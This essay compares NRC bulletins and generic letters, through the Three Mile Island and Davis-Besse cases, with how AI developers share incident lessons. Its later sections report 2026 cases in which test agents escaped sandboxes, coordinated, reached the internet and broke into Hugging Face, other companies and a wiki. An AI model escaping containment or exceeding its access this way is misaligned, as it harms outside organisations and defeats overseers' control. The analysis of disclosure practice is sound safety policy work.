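# NRC generic letters and bulletins as a model for AI safety advisories across developers

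## How an event at one reactor becomes a notice to all of them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants. Congress established it in 1974, and it began work on 19 January 1975, according to TRAIL, a library project that digitises government technical reports. A licensee is a company that holds an NRC licence, here usually to operate a power reactor. When the NRC learns of a matter that may affect more than one licensee, it can send the whole class a notice called a generic communication. Sometimes the NRC only passes on information in these notices, and sometimes it asks every recipient for information or action and requires a written reply. This system is one possible model for AI safety advisories, which are notices that pass a safety lesson from one AI developer to the others, with or without a required response.

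A fault in one reactor often exists in others, because a few vendors designed the US plants and the plants buy parts from the same suppliers. The NRC's *Bulletins* index for 1978 lists decaying rubber components in one manufacturer's solenoid valves and atypical weld material in reactor pressure vessels. Crews trained by the same vendor can also share a mistaken belief about how their plants behave. One such belief contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power.

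### The warning before Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). The valve belongs to the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. With the valve open, pressure fell while the water level in the tank rose. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, although water was escaping through the valve. No serious harm followed. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and after about 20 minutes the crew stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

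On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, another B&W reactor, this time near full power. The operators interpreted the situation the same way and also cut back emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

B&W and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse event. Later in 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that both had disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such a sequence of events. A senior B&W engineer had called for more precise instructions 13 months before the accident, but the warning "fell between the cracks". The Commission judged that heeding it could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident. The company did not tell its customers, and its training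 did not stress that a stuck-open valve amounts to a small leak in the cooling system.

The NRC already had the means to warn every plant. Its bulletins for 1978, the year between the two events, are numbered up to 14. But it seems that nobody had the job of recognizing that a harmless twenty-minute event in Ohio mattered to a plant in Pennsylvania. The agency's habits may even have made this harder. The President's Commission found that once staff had labelled a problem "generic", they could finish licensing an individual plant without resolving it.

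### From the control room to the NRC

Today the path starts with a telephone call. The rule 10 CFR 50.72, which dates from 1983, sets deadlines for different kinds of event, and the version in force in July 2026 is in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A licensee that declares an emergency must tell the NRC right after it has told state or local agencies, and within an hour at most. For lesser events there are three deadlines:

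- One hour, if the plant has departed from its technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) under a rule that permits this in an emergency.
- Four hours, for a shutdown that those specifications require, for most unplanned automatic trips of a running reactor, and for any event in which emergency cooling water entered the reactor system or should have. A planned press release about a health or safety matter also counts.
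- Eight hours, if the licensee finds the plant seriously degraded, or finds a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job.

The words "should have" and "could have" extend the reporting requirement to many near misses, events that did no harm but could readily have led to an incident. If the 1977 Davis-Besse event happened again today, the licensee would have to call the NRC within four hours, even if the event ended calmly. However, a licensee does not have to report the failure of a single component as a threat to a safety function if a working duplicate in the same system could have done the job. During an event, the licensee must also keep calling as conditions change and report any plant behaviour it does not understand.

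The NRC explains in its training material that it needs the fast call because it may have to act at once or may need accurate facts to answer public concern. Warning other plants is a separate, slower job that depends more on the written licensee event report, in which the operator analyses the event and its cause. Under the companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73 (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*), the licensee has 60 days from discovering the event to file the report.

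Under a draft rule, the NRC would stop requiring plants to call in some non-emergency events, on the ground that the events do not matter to safety, need no prompt action from the agency or are recorded elsewhere. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), published in February, lists the draft as part of a wider rule, which staff estimate will be final in November 2026. How much information other plants would lose depends on whether plants still file written reports on the same events.

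### Screening and the choice of instrument

The people who sort through this material and those who write the notices both work in the Generic Communications and Operating Experience Branch, whose acting chief signed a notice in the Federal Register (2026) in February. "Operating experience" is the industry's term for what it learns from events, faults and near misses at working plants.

Under Management Directive 8.18, the NRC's internal rulebook for the programme (NRC, 2009), what happens to an issue depends on whether it applies beyond one plant, how much it matters for safety, and how urgent it is. Any NRC office may propose a notice on a subject within its remit. Stronger types of notice need approval from more senior managers. A branch chief can approve work on an information notice, while a bulletin or generic letter needs an office director or executive team. Staff proposing a bulletin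 or generic letter must also consider other ways to resolve the issue and determine in advance what closing it will require, including whether inspectors will need to verify the work.

The agency has four instruments in current use, which it describes in NRC's *Generic Communications Program*.

The NRC issues a **bulletin** for significant issues of great urgency. It can use one to request information, analyses by a set date, short-term protective action and new commitments, which are a licensee's written undertakings to the agency. The licensee must reply in writing but does not have to do what the NRC requests, because the directive bars staff from using a bulletin to require actions or commitments.

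A **generic letter** can ask for much the same things as a bulletin, but less urgently and usually after NRC staff have discussed the problem with the industry. Like a bulletin, it can request action but not require it. The practice on replies has changed slightly. *Generic Communication Products*, an older NRC comparison, describes the agency as reserving its formal power to demand sworn answers (10 CFR 50.54(f)) mostly for bulletins. The 2009 directive has licensees answer generic letters in writing as well, and the NRC now describes both as "typically" requiring responses.

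The NRC uses a **regulatory issue summary** to state or clarify its position on a technical or policy matter. It may also use one to invite licensees to volunteer information or join a pilot scheme, but not to ask for anything more.

An **information notice** passes on operating experience and requires no reply. NRC's *Information Notices* explains that licensees should still check whether the problem could arise at their own plant and consider how to avoid it.

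| Instrument | Urgency | What the NRC may ask | Reply required? | Public comment first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin | Great | Information, analyses, short-term action, commitments | Yes, in writing | No |
| Generic letter | Usually routine, sometimes emergent | Information, analyses, action, commitments | Typically yes, in writing | Normally, for at least 30 days |
| Regulatory issue summary | Low | Voluntary information or participation only | No | Sometimes |
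| Information notice | Recent news, no deadline | Nothing | No | No |

The 2009 directive also covers two kinds of security advisory, one for threats and one for newly found security weaknesses. The NRC can send threat warnings to only selected licensees.

### Review and publication

A draft bulletin or generic letter goes to the agency's lawyers and to the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, an internal panel that guards against unjustified backfits, which are new or changed requirements on plants that already hold a licence. For reactors, an outside committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, can request a briefing. The staff then inform the agency's commissioners, who can intervene.

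The panel, the advisory committee and the commissioners can all wait to read a bulletin until after it has gone out. A generic letter takes longer. The panel normally reviews it twice, before and after the staff publish the draft in the Federal Register for comment. The public gets at least 30 days to comment, and preferably 60, and staff must deal with the comments before the panel gives its final endorsement. This lets plant engineers point out that a request is mistaken or too costly before it reaches every site. An information notice skips these steps because it contains no requests. The NRC's February 2026 list of planned rules includes one to rescind functions of the reactor safeguards committee, so that committee's part in the process may not last.

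Once a notice is out, the NRC files it in its public document system, posts it on its website and emails it to anyone who subscribes. Plant staff review each notice for relevance and work the applicable ones into training and procedures, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10* (Lochbaum, 2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. Lochbaum thought the programme contributed to safety, but he complained that the overwhelming majority of notices concerned defective or badly handled equipment and very few concerned human performance. That gap is awkward because the lesson from Davis-Besse that failed to reach Three Mile Island was about what operators should do when the valve stuck.

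### How often the NRC uses each instrument

The NRC now rarely issues bulletins or generic letters, the two instruments it uses to ask for action. By Lochbaum's count, it issued 11 bulletins and 7 supplements to bulletins in 1988. The last bulletin listed in the NRC's *Bulletins* index, as of its March 2024 review, was issued on 27 July 2012 and concerned a design vulnerability in plants' electric power systems. The NRC's *Generic Letters* index, as of its March 2023 review, has no entries after 2016, when the NRC wrote about materials that absorb neutrons in spent fuel pools.

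The NRC still issues its lighter instruments, information notices and regulatory issue summaries, at a modest rate. NRC's *Information Notices* (2025) lists six notices, and NRC's *Information Notices* (2026) listed two by mid-February. Few of the eight are about events at reactors. One deals with the degradation of a carbon-fibre material for pipe repairs, a classic shared fault, but two concern medical uses of radiation and another concerns identity documents. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2025) lists five summaries, two of them about how to deal with the agency during and after a government shutdown. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2026) listed five by 29 May, mostly on licensing and scheduling.

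These counts do not show why the NRC nearly stopped issuing the stronger notices. Reactors in an older fleet may share fewer undiscovered faults, and the NRC has other ways to put pressure on a licensee. Licensees can also learn from one another without the NRC.

### The industry's own channel

After Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO's executive vice president explains that members pay for its services and utility chief executives sit on its board. INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry.

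INPO collects more information than the NRC's event reports provide. Stations send it data on components, power history and the number of events, and for about three years they have all reported the same data so that each plant can compare itself with the rest. When an event holds a lesson, INPO writes a report with recommendations for stations. It also monitors plants continuously and sends teams on periodic visits. If the monitoring or visits reveal a large enough gap in performance, INPO documents the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the station until the gap closes. An NRC information notice has no such follow-up. By Place's account, just under 70 percent of stations are in the category that needs the least attention, and the industry has beaten its annual targets for reducing events that could lead to something worse.

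Most of that evidence comes from INPO itself, but there is some outside support. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But regulation tightened over the same decades, so nobody can credit INPO alone for the fleet's record.

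INPO membership is voluntary and rests on the belief that one bad accident would hurt every nuclear company. Newcomers seem less sure of this. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and the other four did not answer. An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Another obstacle, according to Place, is that start-ups want to protect their intellectual property from competitors. INPO has been drafting non-disclosure agreements so that the two sides can talk.

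INPO disputes this more pessimistic view. Its supplier programme has 11 reactor vendors, several of them new to the business, and it had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies. Many of the companies that haven't joined have never built a reactor and have no operating experience to share yet, so some may join once they do. Their absence is still a concern because the NRC plans to cut back inspections at power plants. Nieh has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which the start-ups have not yet shown they share. The duty to report events by telephone under 50.72 falls on companies with an NRC licence, so a pilot reactor that runs on the Energy Department's authorisation alone, and whose developer has stayed out of INPO, would appear to be outside both channels until it goes commercial.

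## How bulletins and generic letters obtain answers, and how well they work

The NRC can use a bulletin or generic letter to make a company answer, but not to make it change anything at its plant. A false answer can bring fines and prosecution.

### The sworn answer

The NRC's power to demand a reply comes from 10 CFR 50.54(f), a condition of every reactor licence. The NRC can ask for a written statement under oath or affirmation at any time before the licence expires, and it uses the statement to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. A company that refuses breaks the terms of its licence.

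The same rule also requires NRC staff to justify a request in writing before sending it, unless they are checking whether a plant complies with its existing licence. They must explain why they need the information and why the safety issue warrants the work of answering. The executive director for operations (the agency's top staff official) or a delegate must approve the justification.

*Generic Communications Overview* (Gillespie, 2003), a presentation by an NRC official, states that every bulletin triggers this duty to reply. The NRC can also make a 50.54(f) request without a bulletin or generic letter. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, it wrote directly to all power reactor licensees and told them to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards.

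A licensee can agree to do what the NRC asks, propose an alternative, or decline and explain why. If the explanation does not satisfy the NRC, the agency needs a different instrument to force a change. The quickest is an order, which can modify, suspend or revoke a licence or tell the company to stop a practice. A new rule binds a whole class of plants but takes longer. A licensee can also apply for an amendment to its own licence that makes its promise binding. The sworn reply can supply the facts that the NRC would need to justify an order, and the licensee knows this when deciding how to respond.

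Under paperwork law, a federal agency must also get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before putting identical questions to ten or more respondents. Waiting for clearance could delay an urgent warning, so OMB has given the NRC standing approvals, one for urgent requests and one for routine ones, according to the NRC's 2009 directive. Nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid clearance number.

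### How the backfit rule limits requests

Reactor owners have long worried that a regulator's "request" is really a requirement. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, partly addresses this worry. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended rule or from a position the NRC staff impose. Before imposing one, the NRC must normally show by analysis that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

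The NRC is exempt from weighing costs against benefits when a plant needs a change to comply with existing requirements or to provide adequate protection, the minimum level of safety that the law demands. It must still document its reasons, but if the danger calls for immediate action, it can act first and document later. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Generic Communications Program* (2005) describes these provisions.

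The NRC reviews bulletins and generic letters under the backfit rule if they request action, even though a licensee may refuse. The Committee to Review Generic Requirements, which advises the executive director, examines the draft, the reasons for it and the supporting analysis. The final package for a generic letter includes a simplified comparison of value and impact and the staff's answers to public comments. The committee's staff even check regulatory issue summaries for wording that could look like a backfit.

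This protects licensees from a series of costly demands whose combined cost nobody has calculated. It also gives NRC staff a reason to ask for information when they would prefer action, because the test for an information request is easier to meet. The NRC's first bulletin on cracked reactor nozzles, in 2001, was a request of this kind.

### From reply to closure

Under the 2009 directive, the technical office responsible for a bulletin or generic letter also coordinates its closure. It can prepare guidance on evaluating the replies, send inspectors to plants, keep a record of each plant's status and write closeout reports. Staff are supposed to explain their evaluations in enough detail for the public to consider the reasons. After closure, the office reviews whether the notice stated the concern clearly and requested the right things, whether licensees answered adequately and whether the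 answers gave the NRC enough information to make a decision.

The office decides which closure steps apply, and inspection is optional. The NRC can therefore close a bulletin or generic letter based largely on licensees' written responses, and how safe that is depends on whether those responses are true.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The programme's hardest test came later at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a stuck valve in 1977 foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. Davis-Besse is a pressurized-water reactor, and its cooling water contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and evaporates, it leaves concentrated acid that can eat through ordinary steel.

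On 17 March 1988, the NRC warned every pressurised water reactor plant in Generic Letter 88-05 that leaking boric acid could corrode reactor steel. It asked licensees for assurance that they had a programme to find small leaks, examine the affected steel and prevent a recurrence. Davis-Besse answered the letter and set up a programme, but its staff carried it out poorly, leaving boric acid deposits on top of the reactor vessel through several refuelling shutdowns.

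A related problem appeared in early 2001 at Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina. Workers found cracks running about 165 degrees around two of the nozzles that carry control rods through the vessel head, the reactor's steel lid. If such a crack grew far enough, the nozzle could break off and leave a hole in the reactor's cooling system. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both Oconee and Davis-Besse.

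On 3 August 2001 the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01 to all operators of pressurized-water reactors. They had 30 days to describe their nozzles, their past inspections and their plans. If a plant was at high risk of cracking and its operator did not intend to inspect it by 31 December 2001, the operator had to explain why the plant would still meet safety requirements until the inspection. The bulletin did not order any plant to shut down by that date.

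Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December but never issued it. After several meetings and letters, the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, and the company offered interim precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

The inspection found cracked nozzles and then, in early March, a cavity that nobody had been looking for. Leaking acid had corroded through more than 6 inches of steel, leaving a hole about 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the cooling water at that spot, and it was not designed to do so.

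The NRC told other plants quickly. It issued an information notice on 12 March, five days after the date the Inspector General gives for the discovery. Bulletin 2002-01 followed on 18 March and required operators of pressurized-water reactors to report on the condition of their vessel heads within 15 days and on their wider boric acid programmes within 60. In February 2003 the agency issued orders requiring specified head inspections. The agency took about 18 months to move from asking about nozzle cracks to requiring inspections for them.

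Investigators also reexamined the letters FirstEnergy sent in autumn 2001, when it was arguing for the later date. The company had misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the vessel head and how much the deposits had hidden. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time. In January 2006 the Justice Department announced that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary would pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, under a deferred prosecution agreement. The company accepted that employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, who received probation and small fines, and acquitted a contractor, Rodney Cook.

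This case arguably supports the programme. A fault at one plant led the NRC to question all the others, and the resulting inspection exposed a much worse fault before it caused an accident. Without Bulletin 2001-01, Davis-Besse would probably have run for at least another six weeks. The penalties also show that a false sworn answer has consequences, although they came more than three years after the statements, too late to inform the NRC's 2001 decision.

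The less flattering reading is that the NRC depended on the licensee's account when the licensee had most to gain from slanting it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have spotted or prevented the corrosion. It also found that the agency had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so staff had borrowed guidance meant for licence changes. Inspectors had chances to notice the deposits before 2001, and the 1988 letter had already described the damage boric acid could do. This reading seems to me the stronger judgement of the agency, though the more favourable one still seems stronger as a judgement of the bulletin.

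### What the Inspector General found in 2005

In March 2004, on the advice of a task force on the near-accident at Davis-Besse, the NRC's commissioners also told staff to find out whether the agency's notices worked in general. The staff reported that the notices were effective. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined that claim, and the programme as a whole, between September 2004 and June 2005. Its auditors reviewed rules, budgets and procedures, analysed security advisories, and interviewed NRC managers, the agency's statistician and representatives of the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

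They found that the evidence for effectiveness was very thin. Staff started with 104 notices, 36 bulletins and 68 generic letters and planned to study six to ten of the most important, but could not agree on which those were. They eventually checked two documents at 12 plants, one of which was a regulatory issue summary, a type not on the original list. The statistician said that neither the planned sample nor the actual one could support a conclusion about the programme. Staff replied that they had only meant to do a case study, but their report to the commissioners implied much more. Some interviewees trusted the programme simply from long experience of using it.

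The auditors showed that, 17 years after Generic Letter 88-05 and three years after the hole at Davis-Besse, the NRC did not know whether the notices were effective.

They also found that central tracking stopped on the day the NRC issued a notice. After that, each plant's project manager decided whether and how to follow up. Staff had at least four databases for this, with overlapping and differing contents. A senior manager who wanted to know how all the plants had responded to one bulletin would have had to collect the answer piece by piece. The programme was small, and the reactor office spent $43,000 and about six staff-years on it in fiscal 2004.

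The most detailed finding concerned the "safeguards advisories" that the NRC's security staff began sending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The staff sent them outside the normal process, which they considered too slow. By January 2005 the agency had issued at least 65 security advisories, counting both these and simple threat warnings, but nobody there could produce a complete list. Forty of the 65 did more than pass on information, and about 14 percent appeared to contain requirements. The safeguards advisories lacked OMB clearance numbers, so licensees had legal grounds to ignore the requests in them.

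The auditors doubted that speed was a good excuse. Bulletin 2002-01 had gone out 11 days after the discovery at Davis-Besse. In 1992 the NRC had issued a bulletin about a radiation therapy device 17 days after a patient's death and one day after learning of a second failure. But both were exceptions, and managers said a notice generally took at least several months.

The Inspector General recommended that the NRC:

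- bring safeguards advisories, and anything else that met the definition of a generic communication, into the formal programme;
- look immediately at adding OMB clearance numbers to them;
- track every notice consistently from start to closure;
- develop a method for measuring whether notices work.

The NRC generally agreed with the auditors. It objected mainly to a draft passage about "enforcing" actions that notices required, since notices cannot impose enforceable requirements. The auditors changed "enforce" to "pursue" but kept the point. The NRC also said that its lawyers had reviewed the advisories since at least 2003, but staff told the auditors that some advisories had skipped this review because the agency was in a hurry.

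The 2009 directive covers many of the same points. It bars staff from using security advisories to require information or action, calls for an agency-wide tracking system, and makes an effectiveness review part of closing each bulletin or generic letter. These changes seem sensible, but the NRC has issued so few bulletins and generic letters since then that there is little evidence of how well they work.

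### The slow closure of Generic Letter 2004-02

Tracking matters more when a notice stays open for longer than most people stay in one job. The best example is Generic Letter 2004-02, which concerns debris in pressurized-water reactors. If a large pipe breaks in one of these reactors, water collects at the bottom of the containment building, and pumps draw it from a pit called a sump and send it back to cool the core. The escaping steam and water can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and enough debris could clog the screens over the sump and keep the pumps from getting enough water.

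The NRC had opened a formal safety issue on blocked sump screens in 1996. On 13 September 2004 it asked operators of pressurized-water reactors to analyse their sumps by September 2005 and finish any changes by the end of 2007. Plants installed much larger screens, often within a few years. Tests then showed that chemicals in the water could react with debris to form a sticky material that blocked screens more easily, and that fine fibres could slip through the screens and collect around the fuel. Each plant had different insulation and a different layout, so an answer for one plant did not settle the question for another.

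The NRC closed the underlying safety issue only in 2019, and it was still closing individual plants' responses to the letter in the 2020s. It had asked for a solution in about three years and took some fifteen to be satisfied that it had one. A generic letter can get every plant to start work on a shared problem without making the problem easier to solve. In this case the larger screens had reduced the risk long before the paperwork ended, so the delay was less alarming than it sounds.

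### What the 2026 overhaul would change

The NRC is now rewriting many of the rules behind this system. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 required it to finish a wholesale revision within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*), making the deadline 23 November 2026.

The most relevant proposal came in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would change the reporting of non-emergency events and of defects, and would update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which is the subject of the backfit rule. The NRC's list of main changes does not include 50.54(f), so the agency's power under that section to demand sworn answers appears likely to survive.

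In September, gHale reported that the public would have up to 30 days to comment once the Federal Register published the proposal. The proposal was still not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

The idea of dropping some event calls predates the executive order and goes back to a petition of August 2018 (Benney, *Petition to Eliminate Nonemergency Event Reporting*). When the NRC (2021) sought views, industry commenters agreed that losing the calls would not hurt their organisations. They named written event reports, inspection reports, generic communications and INPO's database as their main sources of operating experience. These comments are fairly reassuring about what plants learn from one another, although the commenters had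 an interest in making fewer calls. They are less informative about whether NRC staff would be slower to notice a pattern that deserves a bulletin.

A separate proposal from July could also make it harder for the NRC to demand changes. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, it would set new thresholds for changes that the agency initiates under Parts 52 and 53, its newer licensing rules. Most of today's plants hold licences under the older Part 50, so the proposal would mainly affect future reactors.

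In a letter of 18 September, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), some members of Congress questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of 27 rulemakings on safety and independent oversight. They asked for the justification for each significant change and a list of formal objections by NRC staff.

Reduced inspection may matter as much as any of the new rules. NRC staff proposed cutting annualized inspection hours by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The commission adopted significant updates to its reactor oversight process on 30 March 2026, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The staff argue that they can concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. But with fewer hours at each plant, inspectors would have fewer chances to check a licensee's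 written answers against the condition of its equipment.

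## How AI incidents and their lessons reach other developers today

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI posted publicly that its agents were responsible. Within three days, its competitor Anthropic had found similar break-ins in its own records. OpenAI's post prompted that search, much as an NRC bulletin can prompt searches across a whole industry.

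### The breach and the first search

OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of its agents, which are models that pursue a task by themselves using software tools. It had turned some safeguards off to measure the most the agents could do. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but some got stuck, began leaving messages for one another, found a way onto the internet and searched Hugging Face's servers for answers. Nearly all the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

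OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The dates below come from its longer August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | That team |
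| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agent activity causes an outage, then repairs the system and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and widen their access over the next few days | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has compromised its systems | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
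| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and publishes its role | The public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records, halts its hacking tests and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations | Those it could reach |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other developers to search too | The public |

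The first warning came about six weeks before the breach, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents' messages meant. By 8 July, agents had found new ways out of the repaired system. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning from an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox never reached the company's customers. A channel between companies could not have helped at this stage, because OpenAI had not yet realized it had anything to share.

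The public steps after 19 July were largely voluntary. Hugging Face's announcement had warned everyone about an AI attacker, but only OpenAI could reveal that the attacker came from a developer's own test environment, and Anthropic learned from that disclosure where to look. OpenAI had some reason to act quickly, since Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the agents itself. Anthropic was under less pressure, as the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

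### One supplier, several developers

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and they treated real organisations as part of the exercise.

Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident in early August, after the news site The Information reported it (Fortune, 2026). Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this on 18 September, again after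 a press report. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the incidents at several developers, and that all the relevant developers had known since late July.

The supplier passed on the warning roughly seven weeks before Google said anything publicly. Google's silence may not have mattered much to Irregular's customers, since Irregular says it fixed the known faults. A developer that used a different testing firm could learn only from the public posts.

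Many of the NRC's old bulletins covered shared faults like this one. But even a very good notice system would have struggled to stop this one from spreading. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, a month before Google's, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. The late detection seems to have done more harm here than any delay in warning other developers.

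Anthropic's search was also incomplete. Its AI agent scanned about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. If a regulator had demanded a sworn count in July, Anthropic might have given one that was honest but too low. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the fourth incident arose in the same partner's tests. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

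Fixing one supplier would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August. A Claude model took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, and this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Some incidents became public because outsiders investigated. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in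 The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The public record depends heavily on which companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. These counts don't show whose models misbehave most. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

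### The industry's sharing agreement

The nearest thing AI has to INPO's exchange of operating experience is an agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its members signed the agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three categories of information:

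- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as ways around its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission, and the people behind those attempts;
- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

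A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security, not to build a better product. Permitted uses include testing models, improving safeguards and monitoring, planning for incidents, doing safety research and finding weaknesses in the company's own systems. This restriction, together with legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, is meant to let competitors speak candidly.

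Members can share near misses under the agreement. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting, because a very broad duty to report could make the serious cases harder to spot and companies more guarded. It also warns against letting participation trigger a duty to report to a regulator. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum describes no deadline for it and no requirement that other members say what they did with a warning.

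The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples. It is less clear whether sharing helped with the summer's incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public post prompted its search. Members may have exchanged more in private, but a badly configured test environment at a supplier doesn't fit neatly into the three categories, and Irregular is not among the six participants.

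### State laws in California and New York

Legal duties to report incidents are newer and mostly concern severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with two of them, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

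- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
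- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind could plausibly have applied. OpenAI has called the breach its most severe event of this type, and a law that doesn't cover it will also exclude nearly all near misses. By contrast, the nuclear rule on telephone reports requires licensees to report some conditions that merely could have disabled a safety system.

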